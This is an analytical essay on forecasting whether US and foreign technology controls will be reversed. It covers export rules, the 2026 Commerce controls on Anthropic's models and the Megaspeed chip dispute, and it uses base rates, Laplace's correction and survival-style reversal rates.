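For years, a company on the US export blacklist could keep buying through a subsidiary that was not on it. BIS ended this on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any firm that listed companies own by half or more. On 9 October, China announced broad new controls on rare earths. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, Washington agreed to suspend the rule for a year in exchange for Beijing suspending its controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm.

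The suspension took effect on 10 November, 42 days after the rule. The law firm ArentFox Schiff noted that Bessent announced it in a television interview on 30 October, before BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that wrote the rule. Bessent was running the trade talks with China. For export controls on China, the state of those talks was a better guide to policy than anything BIS had published about the merits of the rule.

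BIS has since extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Bessent had signalled in September that an extension was coming, according to Kharon, which sells sanctions data. During the suspension, BIS still expects exporters to check whether a subsidiary is acting as a front.

Because the suspension of the Affiliates Rule has an end date, the rule will take effect again automatically if officials do nothing. The TikTok pauses worked the same way, and Trump renewed them every time. A forecaster who assumes that inaction is the most likely outcome can therefore predict that a restriction will return even though the people who suspended it are still in office and still want the deal.

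### Eighteen days without Fable

In May 2025 Commerce called the Diffusion Rule "ill-conceived", partly because of the burden it put on American AI companies. Thirteen months later Commerce imposed a heavier burden on one of those companies, Anthropic. Anthropic's newest models were Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safety filters for selected customers. Amazon warned the government that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and officials spent hours on the phone asking Anthropic to deal with the problem. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to withdraw the model, Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune (2026).

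On 12 June Lutnick, at Trump's direction, sent Anthropic a letter that barred all foreign nationals from using the two models. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei realised that the company would have to take the models offline and called Lutnick back that night, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Commerce has often sent such letters about chips, but *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security, calls this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign staff.

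The usual camps did not divide over the controls. David Sacks defended them, though he had dismissed a voluntary testing order three weeks earlier. A position model built on the May dispute would have predicted that he would strongly oppose any such step. Bessent, the cabinet member Anthropic had found easiest to deal with, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, were both on the calls that led to the controls, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Most of the public criticism came from outside the administration, in a letter from cybersecurity experts who wrote that other leading models had the same weakness.

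Anthropic's offer was the turning point, as no faction inside the government was campaigning for the models' return. The company sent engineers to Washington to work with several agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos in the last week of June. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

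As in ZTE's deal, the company accepted supervision and the department kept its threat in place. Unlike in ZTE's case, forecasters had a helpful early statement from Sacks, who said within two days of the letter that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return as soon as possible. When officials publicly name a condition for reversal that the other side can meet in weeks, that is a strong hint that the action will be short. But officials sounded just as conciliatory about Huawei in June 2019, so the hint is weaker when the condition is vague.

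### India, Britain and the European Union

On 1 March 2024 India's IT ministry advised internet platforms to get the government's permission before offering AI models that were unreliable or still in testing. It did so after Google's Gemini chatbot gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that angered ministers. Start-up founders and investors objected at once. A junior minister said on 4 March that start-ups were exempt, and on 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but still asked platforms to label unreliable models and AI-generated content. As with a letter from Commerce, one ministry could issue and replace the advisory on its own.

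In the King's Speech of July 2024, Britain's new Labour government promised legislation covering developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers then delayed the bill several times, partly because they did not want to get ahead of the Trump administration, and had not introduced one by the end of 2025. Because there was no initial action to reverse, the case belongs on a separate list of promised actions that never came, and counting it as a reversal would inflate the total.

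The European Union passed a law to postpone part of its AI Act. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and required makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to meet detailed duties from 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were running late, and dozens of large European firms asked for a pause. In July 2025 a spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, publicly ruled one out, but on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Parliament and the member governments both had to agree, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. Most of the duties now apply from December 2027 or August 2028.

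The proposal's text was public 250 days before it became law, and the votes and negotiating sessions were on a public calendar. The main uncertainty was whether the institutions would finish before 2 August. Nobody outside a few offices in Washington had comparable warning of the Affiliates Rule or the Anthropic letter. The spokesman's denial shows that even in Brussels, a firm statement from an official was a poor guide to policy four months ahead.

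### Controls that held

Controls that stay in place usually get less news coverage than reversals. On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for chips sold to China above a set level of performance. Nvidia then made versions that fell just outside the limits, so in October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits to cover those chips too. The main threshold has stayed in place through a change of president and a trade truce. The H200 approval did not alter it. BIS still requires a licence for that chip but now judges applications differently. Trump did not agree to sales of Nvidia's best processors, the Blackwell and Rubin families.

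The October 2022 rule can count as a control that held or as one that a president reversed, depending on whether the question is about the licence requirement or the chance of getting a licence. A forecaster can reasonably count it once under each heading, as long as the headings are clear.

In Biden's last weeks, BIS issued the Diffusion Rule and, in the same week, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which presumes that advanced chips from contract factories are restricted AI chips unless a trusted company designed or packaged them. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule within four months, but in November 2026 it moved to tighten the foundry rule. Because BIS issued both under Biden, their origin cannot explain the difference. The Diffusion Rule put limits on friendly countries and on Nvidia's sales to them, while the foundry rule was aimed at smuggling to China. The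 controls on advanced memory chips for AI that BIS announced on 2 December 2024 have also stayed in place.

Morrison Foerster writes that BIS has expanded its chip controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". This fits the record better than a description of constant retreat. But the cases below are well-known ones and leave out lesser-known controls that nobody challenged, so any reversal rate computed from them will overstate how often governments back down.

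| Action and first day | What turned it | Days until reversal | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip, 16 April 1993 | Security flaw, weak sales, Congress | 460 | A federal standard until 2015 |
| Conditions on encryption exports, 30 December 1996 | Industry, foreign rivals, broken codes | 1,110 | Technical review; embargoes |
| ZTE supply ban, 16 April 2018 | Trump's talks with Xi; a settlement | 88 | A ten-year ban in reserve |
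| Huawei listing, 15 May 2019 | – | Not reversed | The listing; temporary licences lapsed in 2020 |
| Refusal of H200-class sales to China, 7 October 2022 | Trump's view of Huawei's progress | 1,158 | Case-by-case licences with conditions |
| Chip performance threshold, 7 October 2022 | – | Not reversed | The licence requirement |
| Wider chip limits, 17 October 2023 | – | Not reversed | The licence requirement |
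| Biden's AI order, 30 October 2023 | Election | 448 | The testing unit, renamed |
| India's AI advisory, 1 March 2024 | Protest from start-ups | 14 | Labelling advice |
| EU high-risk duties, 1 August 2024 | Late standards, industry pressure | 725 | The same duties, later |
| Controls on AI memory chips, 2 December 2024 | – | Not reversed | The controls |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 15 January 2025 | New administration; industry and allies | 118 | The text until November 2026, then parts of it |
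| Foundry Due Diligence Rule, January 2025 | – | Not reversed | The rule, with tightening published in November 2026 |
| TikTok ban, 19 January 2025 | New president | 1 | The law; a sale a year later |
| H20 licence requirement, 9 April 2025 | Trade truce, Nvidia's lobbying | 96 | Licensing; a 15% payment |
| Block on chip-design software, late May 2025 | Trade truce | About 40 | No special restriction |
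| Affiliates Rule, 29 September 2025 | Swap for Chinese rare-earth controls | 42 | A suspended rule, due back 10 January 2027 |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | Anthropic's commitments | 18 | The power to reimpose them |

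## Turning past cases into a base rate

Officials reversed 13 of the 18 technology decisions in the table of past cases, or 72%, but that figure would usually be far off as a forecast for the next decision. It doesn't specify a time period, although one reversal took a day and another more than three years. It also comes from well-known cases, some of which are known because officials backed down. A usable base rate needs a defined reference class, an allowance for time, and a comparison with larger counts.

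### Choosing the cases first

It is safest to write down the criterion for including cases before looking up how any of them ended. "Every rule on advanced chips that BIS has published since October 2022" works because someone else could apply it and get the same list. "Cases like the Anthropic letter" is too vague, because a forecaster who expects Commerce to back down will think of ZTE, while one who expects it to hold firm will think of Huawei. The criterion should also define a reversal and specify when counting stops. The count should include every action that fits, even those that have drawn no attention since.

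The class makes a great difference to the answer. The figures below give the share of actions that officials reversed within three months.

| Reference class | Actions | Reversed within three months | Raw share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls aimed at one company (ZTE, Huawei, TikTok, Nvidia's H20, Anthropic) | 5 | 3 | 60% | 57% |
| All actions in the table | 18 | 6 | 33% | 35% |
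| Rules and orders that apply to everyone | 12 | 2 | 17% | 21% |
| Export rules that apply to everyone | 8 | 1 | 13% | 20% |

(The block on chip-design software went to a handful of companies, so it appears only in the row for all actions.)

The corrected share is (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of reversals and *n* is the number of actions. This is the same as adding two imaginary cases, one reversed and one not. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the formula in the eighteenth century for someone who starts with no idea what the rate is. The correction matters most when there are few past actions. If officials had reversed none of five actions, the raw share would be an implausible 0%, and the corrected share would be 14%.

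The estimate falls from 57% for controls aimed at one company to 21% for rules that apply to everyone. The five one-company cases look most like a new letter to an AI developer, but with only three reversals in five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four-fifths. Small changes in method also move the 57% figure. Congress wrote the TikTok ban, so a forecaster could fairly drop it, which lowers the corrected share to 50%. Stretching the window to 100 days brings in the H20 and raises the share to 71%. Dropping Huawei because "it was different" raises it to 67%, but this change is the most suspect because Huawei looks different mainly in hindsight.

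One compromise is to start from the broad rate and adjust it using the narrow cases. The forecaster replaces Laplace's two imaginary cases with five at the 21% rate of the general rules, which gives (3 + 5 × 0.21) ÷ (5 + 5), or about 41%. Adding ten gives 34%. The number to add depends on how similar the forecaster judges a control on one company to be to other technology rules.

The 18 cases are also not fully independent. The chip threshold and the refusal of H200-class sales began with the same rule, and talks with China lay behind the retreats on the H20, chip-design software and the Affiliates Rule. The cases therefore provide less information than 18 independent decisions would, and the estimate is less certain than its decimal places make it look.

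### Allowing for time

Five of the 18 actions were still in force on 5 December 2026. Statisticians call such cases censored, because the count stopped before their outcomes were known. Treating them as permanent understates the rate of reversal, since some may still be reversed, while leaving them out overstates it.

The usual solution is to count time instead of cases. Add up the months that every action spent in force, ending at its reversal or at the date of the count, and divide the number of reversals by that total. The 13 reversed actions lasted 142 months between them, and the other five had lasted 225 months so far:

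λ = 13 ÷ (142 + 225) = 0.035 reversals per month in force

If the monthly reversal rate λ is constant, the chance of a reversal within *t* months is 1 − exp(−λ*t*), which gives 10% for three months and 35% for a year. Leaving out the five surviving actions would raise λ to 0.092 and the two probabilities to 24% and 67%, so excluding unfinished cases can double a forecast.

But officials reversed 33% of the actions within three months, not 10%, so the rate is not constant. Splitting the time into two periods shows when it changes.

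| Age of the action | Reversals | Months in force | Rate per month | Chance of reversal in three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | 6 | 43 | 0.141 | 34% |
| After three months | 7 | 324 | 0.022 | 6% |
| Both together | 13 | 367 | 0.035 | 10% |

An action that has survived its first three months is much less likely to be reversed than a new one. This is probably partly because fragile actions are reversed early, leaving those that had stronger support from the start. Either way, a forecaster should choose a rate based on the action's age. For an action past its first three months, the chance of reversal over the next year is 1 − exp(−0.022 × 12), or about 23%. Two of the seven later reversals came with a change of president, so the 6% quarterly rate is too high for an ordinary quarter and too low for the first months of a new administration.

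### Remembered reversals, forgotten continuity

The most common mistake with base rates is to build the list of cases from memory, because people remember a reversal better than a rule that stayed in force. Fortune (2025), for example, listed plans that President Trump had not carried out, including a 100% tariff on computer chips that he announced in August and had not imposed by the end of the year. Such a list is accurate, but it can't provide a base rate because it leaves out everything he did carry out.

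Publicity also distorts impressions of how active a president is. Trump's executive actions in 2017 drew great attention, but the political scientist Sharece Thrower found that he used them as often as his immediate predecessors had, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study* (2019). Numbers have risen since, and States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* (2026) counted 292 executive orders between 20 January 2025 and 22 October 2026. Few people outside government could name thirty of them, and those thirty would not be a representative sample.

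A rough correction needs two guesses, the share of reversals that made it onto the list and the share of continuing actions that did:

true odds of reversal = listed odds × (share of continuing actions listed ÷ share of reversals listed)

Suppose the table of past cases caught 90% of the early reversals of major technology actions, but only 30% of the actions that survived their first three months. The table's odds of early reversal are 6 to 12, or 0.5. Multiplying by 0.3 ÷ 0.9 gives 0.167, which lowers the probability from 33% to 14%. The same adjustment lowers the one-company class from 60% to 33%. A forecaster can replace these guesses with evidence by counting every action in one category, such as everything BIS issued on chips in a single year, and checking how much of it was already in the table.

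The correction can go too far. People usually ask whether Commerce will lift a control because it was front-page news when Commerce imposed it. The ZTE ban and the controls on Anthropic's models were in the headlines well before anyone knew how they would end, so the right comparison for the next such case is other actions that were famous from the start. The correction should cover only fame that came with the reversal. For a prominent control on one company, an estimate between the corrected 33% and the uncorrected 57% is reasonable. The lower figures fit better for a technical rule that only trade lawyers noticed.

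### Tariff threats

Tariff decisions have been counted more thoroughly than any others in Trump's second term. Bloomberg's *Trump carries out one in four tariff threats* (2026) describes how two of its economists, Nicole Gorton-Caratelli and Chris Kennedy, reviewed 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations from the November 2024 election to late January 2026. Trump had followed through on about a quarter and had withdrawn or not yet imposed about 43%. The remaining third or so fell in between, which would include investigations still running.

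Because the economists put "withdrawn" and "not yet imposed" together, their tally has the censoring problem described above. A threat from January 2026 had had only days to be carried out. The quarter is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of the share Trump will eventually carry out. It is still high for a short deadline, since the older threats had had more than a year. The threats he walked back also tended to be the most eye-catching ones, which would have raised the average US tariff drastically or upset the truce with China. However, CSIS's *The Emperor’s Wardrobe Malfunction* points out that he carried out his threats against Brazil.

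Even where Trump acted, he often did less than he had announced. York and Kraschel (2025), in *IEEPA Tariffs Are Down from April Threats*, calculated that the tariffs he first proposed under emergency powers would have added 23.2 percentage points to the average US rate, while those in force by mid-November 2025 added 10.8. A yes-or-no question about whether he "imposed the tariffs" would miss that gap. The Tax Foundation also counted more than 50 changes to US tariff policy in the months after his first escalation with China.

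Tariffs also show why a count of reversals should track the policy as well as the legal document. The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, and the administration began rebuilding them under other laws. *Trump's New Tariffs* (Froman, 2026) reports that by July the new duties, imposed or planned, were close to the original level. A tally of legal acts would record a reversal in February, but importers would have seen a temporary drop in duties.

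NDTV's *Donald Trump Has Threatened To Impose More Tariffs Than He Actually Has* attributes Trump's retreats to retaliation, above all China's block on rare earths, and to falling stock and bond prices. *Reading the “TACO” Index* (Yasaku, 2026), by an economist at the Daiwa Institute of Research in Japan, tries to measure the pressure on him with an equally weighted index of share prices, the ten-year interest rate, the dollar and his approval rating. (TACO is traders' shorthand for "Trump Always Chickens Out".) In disputes over tariffs, the Federal Reserve and Iran, Trump softened days or weeks after the index peaked. The peaks were mostly around 0.4 to 0.6 for tariffs and Iran, but in the Federal Reserve dispute he softened after a peak of only 0.2. Yasaku acknowledges that there are too few episodes for a statistical test and that the index misses what happens inside the administration.

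This evidence partly applies to AI. Trump is still the final decider and can act alone, so 25% is a sensible starting estimate of the chance that he will fully impose an AI measure he has publicly threatened. It is a poor guide to how long a measure already in force will last. Commerce's letter to Anthropic took effect the evening it arrived, without weeks of threats beforehand. A control on one AI company is also unlikely to push up the ten-year interest rate, so the pressure that Yasaku measures would often be missing. Limits on chip sales are a better match because they hurt large listed companies and invite Chinese retaliation.

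### Revoked executive orders

Executive orders have the longest record. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) analysed nearly 6,500 of them, from 1937 to January 2021. Excluding ceremonial orders, such as those closing offices for a holiday, presidents never revoked 74%. They are much more likely to ignore an order than to revoke it. An order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the term after it was signed, and about 4.5 points more if the next president came from the other party.

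Presidents made about 29% of all revocations to their own orders. Given the overall revocation rate, this means presidents revoked about 7% of the orders they signed. Spread over a four-year term, the chance that a president revokes a given order of his own in any three months is about half a percent. That rate is the starting point for a question such as whether Trump will revoke his June 2026 order on AI models by next spring, and the factional fight over the order justifies adding only a few percentage points. This estimate doesn't cover whether officials will carry out the order.

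Lowande and Poznansky also separated orders that move or release property, money or staff, and so are hard to undo, from orders that mainly set rules and procedures. Presidents revoked 21% of the first group and 30% of the second. Most AI orders set up task forces, reports and testing schemes, so they belong in the second group. An order handing over federal land for data centres would belong in the first.

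A smaller count gives a similar result. In Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee found that later presidents had reversed 508, or 12%, of the 4,244 orders issued from Truman to Obama. Only 14% of those reversals came in a new president's first 60 days, despite the campaign promises. But they credit no president with more than 64 reversals, while Lowande and Poznansky report that a single order of Ronald Reagan's in 1986 revoked more than 360. Pfiffner and Lee must have left that order out or counted it differently. Reagan's order accounts for about 23% of the revocations in an earlier dataset, and the White House called everything it cancelled obsolete or inactive, so a count of revocations can include a lot of routine housekeeping.

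Adjustments to the base rate for political conditions are less reliable than the base rate itself. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) studied why some executive orders outlast others. Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in its data and reran the analysis. They found that the effect of most political factors could be positive, negative or negligible, depending on which other variables they included. The effect of disagreement between the president who issued an order and the sitting president was the most robust.

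Trump revoked 91 of President Biden's orders in January and February 2025, 67 of them in a single order, according to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*. By the end of his first year he had revoked 104 of 162, or 64%, by The Washington Times's count (2026), more than five times the earlier rate of 11%. There was some warning, since Biden had set a record by revoking 42 of Trump's orders in his first 100 days. For the next change of party in the White House, the last two handovers are a better reference class than the previous eighty years, though two cases leave a wide range. The general rate hardly matters if the winning party has promised to repeal a specific order, as the Republicans did with Biden's AI order.

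### Planned rules and their dates

Twice a year, US agencies publish the Unified Agenda, a list of the rules they are working on, with a timetable for each. The Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* explains that the groups of entries include rules on which the agency expects to act within 12 months and "long-term" rules on which it does not. Even at its shortest in decades, in autumn 2017, the list held 3,209 rules, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Chapter 7*.

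The most detailed test of the regulatory agenda's dates is old. *Reinventing the Regulatory Agenda* (Groseclose, 1994) compared seven editions from 1989 to 1992 with what the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then did under the Clean Air Act. The EPA missed 86% of its dates for publishing proposed rules. On average, it missed those dates by almost five months and its dates for final rules by nearly four, although the final rules were further along. Congress had just given the agency a huge new workload, so its usual miss rate may be lower than 86%.

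A statutory deadline is good evidence that a rule will appear but weak evidence of when. *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, which covers ten years of proposed rules, found that agencies were more likely to finish a rule if it had a statutory deadline, but that their published target dates were then less accurate because the rules came out later than forecast. Agencies missed about 1,400 (52%) of 2,684 dated deadlines that Congress set over twenty years, according to R Street's *Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report says*.

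These counts are a fairly good guide to AI rules that must go through public comment. If an agency says it will propose a rule in March, a forecaster might put the chance that it does so by the end of March at 15% to 40%, with late summer the most likely time. An entry marked "long-term" justifies a probability close to zero for this year. But many AI decisions never appear in the Agenda. Executive orders and letters to companies are not agency rules, and BIS can issue an export rule without proposing it first. ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, notes that agencies may issue rules the Agenda did not predict. A missing entry is therefore only mild evidence that no rule is coming.

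### The default, and when to leave it

For a deadline within about three months, the default forecast is no formal change by that date. The counts vary in quality, but most support this forecast. For an action that has already lasted three months, the table of past cases implies a 6% chance of reversal in the next three, or about 2% after the correction for memory. For a president's own executive order, the figure is below 1%. Announced measures usually arrive late, smaller than promised, or not at all. The forecast should be low but above zero, because over a series of such questions, an unexpected change will eventually happen before a deadline.

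The default fits poorly in an action's first three months, particularly if the action targets a single company that can offer something in return. The chance of reversal is then a third or more, and a forecaster who writes 5% out of habit will score badly. The default also fits poorly around a change of party in the White House, and when a measure is causing market losses or foreign retaliation that the president can end by backing down.

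Suspensions with an end date need a separate base rate, the share that officials renew, because the restriction returns if they do nothing. Trump extended the TikTok pause all four times it came up in 2025, Commerce renewed Huawei's temporary licence five times out of six, and BIS has extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule once. Officials therefore renewed in ten of eleven cases, or 85% after Laplace's correction. Those cases come from only three disputes, so an estimate of 75% to 80% is safer.

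On 19 November 2026, BIS published a rule that added licence requirements for chips going to certain foreign data centres. A forecaster might ask whether BIS will withdraw, suspend or stop enforcing those requirements within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. The closest class is export rules that apply to everyone. One of the eight rules in that class was reversed early, which gives a corrected share of 20%, and adjusting for forgotten rules lowers that to about 8%. A reasonable starting estimate is about 12%. The one early reversal was the Affiliates Rule, which Washington suspended in a deal with China. That suspension ends on 10 January, within the 90 days, so the two governments have a reason to be bargaining over export controls then. This justifies raising the estimate to perhaps 15%, and much further if Beijing announces new restrictions of its own.

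## From announcement to action

A count of reversals starts when a government acts, but many forecasting questions come up earlier, when the president has reportedly agreed to something and no agency has issued it. President Truman thought this stage would surprise his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to an army. Eisenhower would give orders from the president's desk, Truman predicted, "and nothing will happen". The political scientist Richard Neustadt's *Presidential Power* (1960) made the remark famous and argued that presidents mostly have to persuade people who formally work for them. Approval and a change in policy are therefore separate events, and each needs its own probability. In 2026 a dispute over Nvidia's chips led to a gap of about six months between the two.

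### Three approvals

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and its customers include Chinese firms. The export rules did not cover renting to those firms, but they did prohibit shipping restricted chips into China. In 2024, Commerce investigators began to examine whether Megaspeed had shipped such chips there, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The company has said there is "no evidence" of such exports.

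*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 11 November 2026) reported that President Trump had approved action in May, in August and on 5 November against suspected diversion, but that Commerce had not carried it out. In May a classified memo had warned Trump about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed employee whom US intelligence suspected of working for China. Bessent, Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, then pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to act. According to one source, Lutnick and Kessler refused.

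The meeting of 5 November began in the Situation Room, where Bessent, Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer all wanted the curbs. Lutnick seemed to agree, then said he needed to check with the president. The others had heard that before, so they took him to the Oval Office the same afternoon. Trump phoned Elon Musk, who backed the curbs, and Lutnick warned of a trade war with China. Trump decided to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", and six days later Commerce had still issued nothing.

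A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported that the White House had not responded either. But two days after the Axios story, Bessent confirmed part of it on television. He said that Treasury, State, Defense and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on an export control list for months, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to the Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). AFP's *Political fallout widens in Nvidia spy scandal* (2026) called this a rare rebuke of one cabinet department by another.

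By then Commerce was under more pressure to act. Huang had resigned on 12 November over the reports about Megaspeed, and members of Congress wanted to know why Commerce had not acted. BIS issued its rule against remote access within days, then listed Megaspeed.

| Date | Event | Days after the third approval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2026 | Date on BIS's press release about the remote-access rule | 10 |
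| 16 November | BIS files the rule for public inspection | 11 |
| 19 November | The rule appears in the *Federal Register* and takes effect | 14 |
| 23 November | BIS files the listing of Megaspeed and six other firms | 18 |
| 25 November | Publication date of the listing | 20 |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese firms must have a licence | 104 |

Sources disagree about when the rule took effect. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported on 16 November that it took effect immediately, while Morrison Foerster dates it from publication on 19 November. A forecasting question with a deadline of 17 November could have resolved either way, depending on which source the judge used.

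Commerce added seven firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption that BIS will refuse licences to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a significant risk of diversion, not actual diversion. The decision formally belonged to a committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury, which can add a firm by majority vote under the export regulations. By Bessent's account, State, Defense and Treasury had supported the listing for months, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, so their votes were of little use until Commerce was ready.

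### Disobedience or a soft yes

The Axios account should be discounted somewhat, because Caputo and Curi relied on six unnamed people and the quotations mostly favour the officials who wanted the curbs. Stories of disobeyed presidents have turned out to be exaggerated before. Robert Kennedy wrote that his brother had ordered American missiles out of Turkey before the Cuban crisis and was angry to find them still there. Historians later found no such order, only a request in August 1962 to study how the missiles might be removed.

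Trump's approvals may not have been firm either. One official told Axios that Lutnick had previously met Trump in private to change his mind, so the curbs may be missing partly because Trump reversed himself. On 16 November Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Bessent on AI chip curbs* that Lutnick went with Trump to China. Trump probably would not have taken him if he believed Lutnick had defied him three times.

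If Commerce was obstructing a firm decision by Trump, his approvals are reliable whenever the responsible department agrees with them. If he was saying yes to whoever was in the room, an approval is weak evidence on any subject where someone with access to him disagrees. The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations, but it doesn't show precisely how much each contributed. Either way, a report that "Trump has approved" something should change a forecast much less than the document itself would.

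### Faster in the other direction

The same department could work quickly that year. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and BIS had a regulation in force 38 days later. Action against diversion took about six months from Trump's first reported approval. Lutnick and Kessler favoured the H200 sales and resisted the action against diversion.

According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026), three people told The Information that Kessler had also pressed staff to approve H200 export licences, and two of them said he sometimes did so over the objections of other departments. Nvidia, however, says that review took more than half a year and came with strict conditions.

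On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures. Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) cites the Washington Post's count of almost 580,000 approved Nvidia chips. The total of 879,868 in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) also includes AMD's chips. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. The Pentagon lists both companies as having ties to the Chinese military, which may explain why other departments objected.

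Few of these chips reached China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of them in the third quarter, before it stopped shipping them in November. If each cost around $25,000, that was fewer than 100,000 chips, or about a sixth of what BIS had approved for the company. Stanciuc reports that H200s were piling up in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission to import them. Because American officials control the licence but not the sale, a forecast about chips reaching China also needs the probability that a licensed sale goes through.

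Bessent's position also shows how narrow the November dispute was. On 13 November he was publicly frustrated with Commerce. A week later, after the remote-access rule came out, he told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older chips needed no further limits. Anyone who had read the dispute as hawks against doves would have expected him to seek limits on H200 sales next.

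By early December, the argument had moved to Congress. Huang, whom Nvidia's board had reinstated on 23 November, answered lawmakers' questions on 1 and 3 December. Lutnick is due to testify under oath to senators on the 17th, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026). The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review chip licences for China. No criminal charges over Megaspeed had been made public by 1 December, and Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

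### Audits of AI orders

Cabinet members do not fight over most tasks in an executive order. Counts of how agencies carry out these undisputed tasks give a base rate for the ordinary case.

In 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University published the first systematic count of how many federal AI requirements agencies had carried out. They identified 45 requirements in two of Trump's first-term orders, from 2019 and 2020, and a 2020 law on AI in government. They could verify from public documents that agencies had met some of these requirements, but fewer than 40%. One of the orders told agencies to publish plans describing their authority to regulate AI, and 88% of the agencies they examined had not. Nearly half had not published the required list of their own uses of AI, including some that were clearly using it. Agencies may have met other requirements without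 saying so publicly, so the true share could be higher.

President Biden's order of October 2023 had a far better reported record. Another Stanford group divided it into 150 requirements, most with a deadline and a responsible office. A year later the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due by then, more than a hundred, on schedule. GAO, Congress's auditor, checked 13 of the requirements, on management and hiring, and found that agencies had carried out all of them. Part of the improvement must come from the government assessing its own work, but Biden's staff also tracked the order closely and gave most tasks a deadline within the following year, which the earlier orders often did not.

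Trump's orders since January 2025 set fewer tasks, and agencies have usually finished the prominent ones a little late.

| Task | Due | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Budget office revises its rules on agencies' use and purchase of AI | 24 March 2025 | 3 April 2025 |
| White House publishes an AI Action Plan | 22 July 2025 | 23 July 2025 |
| Commerce sets up a programme to export American AI | 21 October 2025 | 21 October 2025, in outline |
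| Budget office issues guidance against ideological bias in AI the government buys | 20 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Justice Department forms a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Treasury forms a clearinghouse for software flaws | 2 July 2026 | Launched 14 July 2026 |

Two of the six tasks were done on time, which gives 38% after Laplace's correction. All six were done within three weeks of the deadline, which gives 88%. On a strict reading, the export programme was late, because Commerce began by asking the public how it should work, while the order had called for proposals from companies. All six tasks drew attention, and agencies probably did worse on obscure ones. For a well-known task with a date and a named official, reasonable starting estimates for completion are about 40% by the deadline and 80% to 85% a month later.

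The 1 August deadline in the June 2026 order on AI models is harder to score, because officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. No public document shows whether they finished it by 1 August. The question "finished by 31 August" resolves yes based on press reports, and "published by 31 August" resolves no. The audit method that Lawrence, Cui and Ho used would count the task as unverified.

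### Multiplying the links

The separate probabilities form a chain:

P(policy in force six months after publication) = P(approved) × P(published, given approval) × P(still in force six months later, given publication)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The second is the probability that officials publish a measure the president has approved, and the third is the probability that a published measure lasts.

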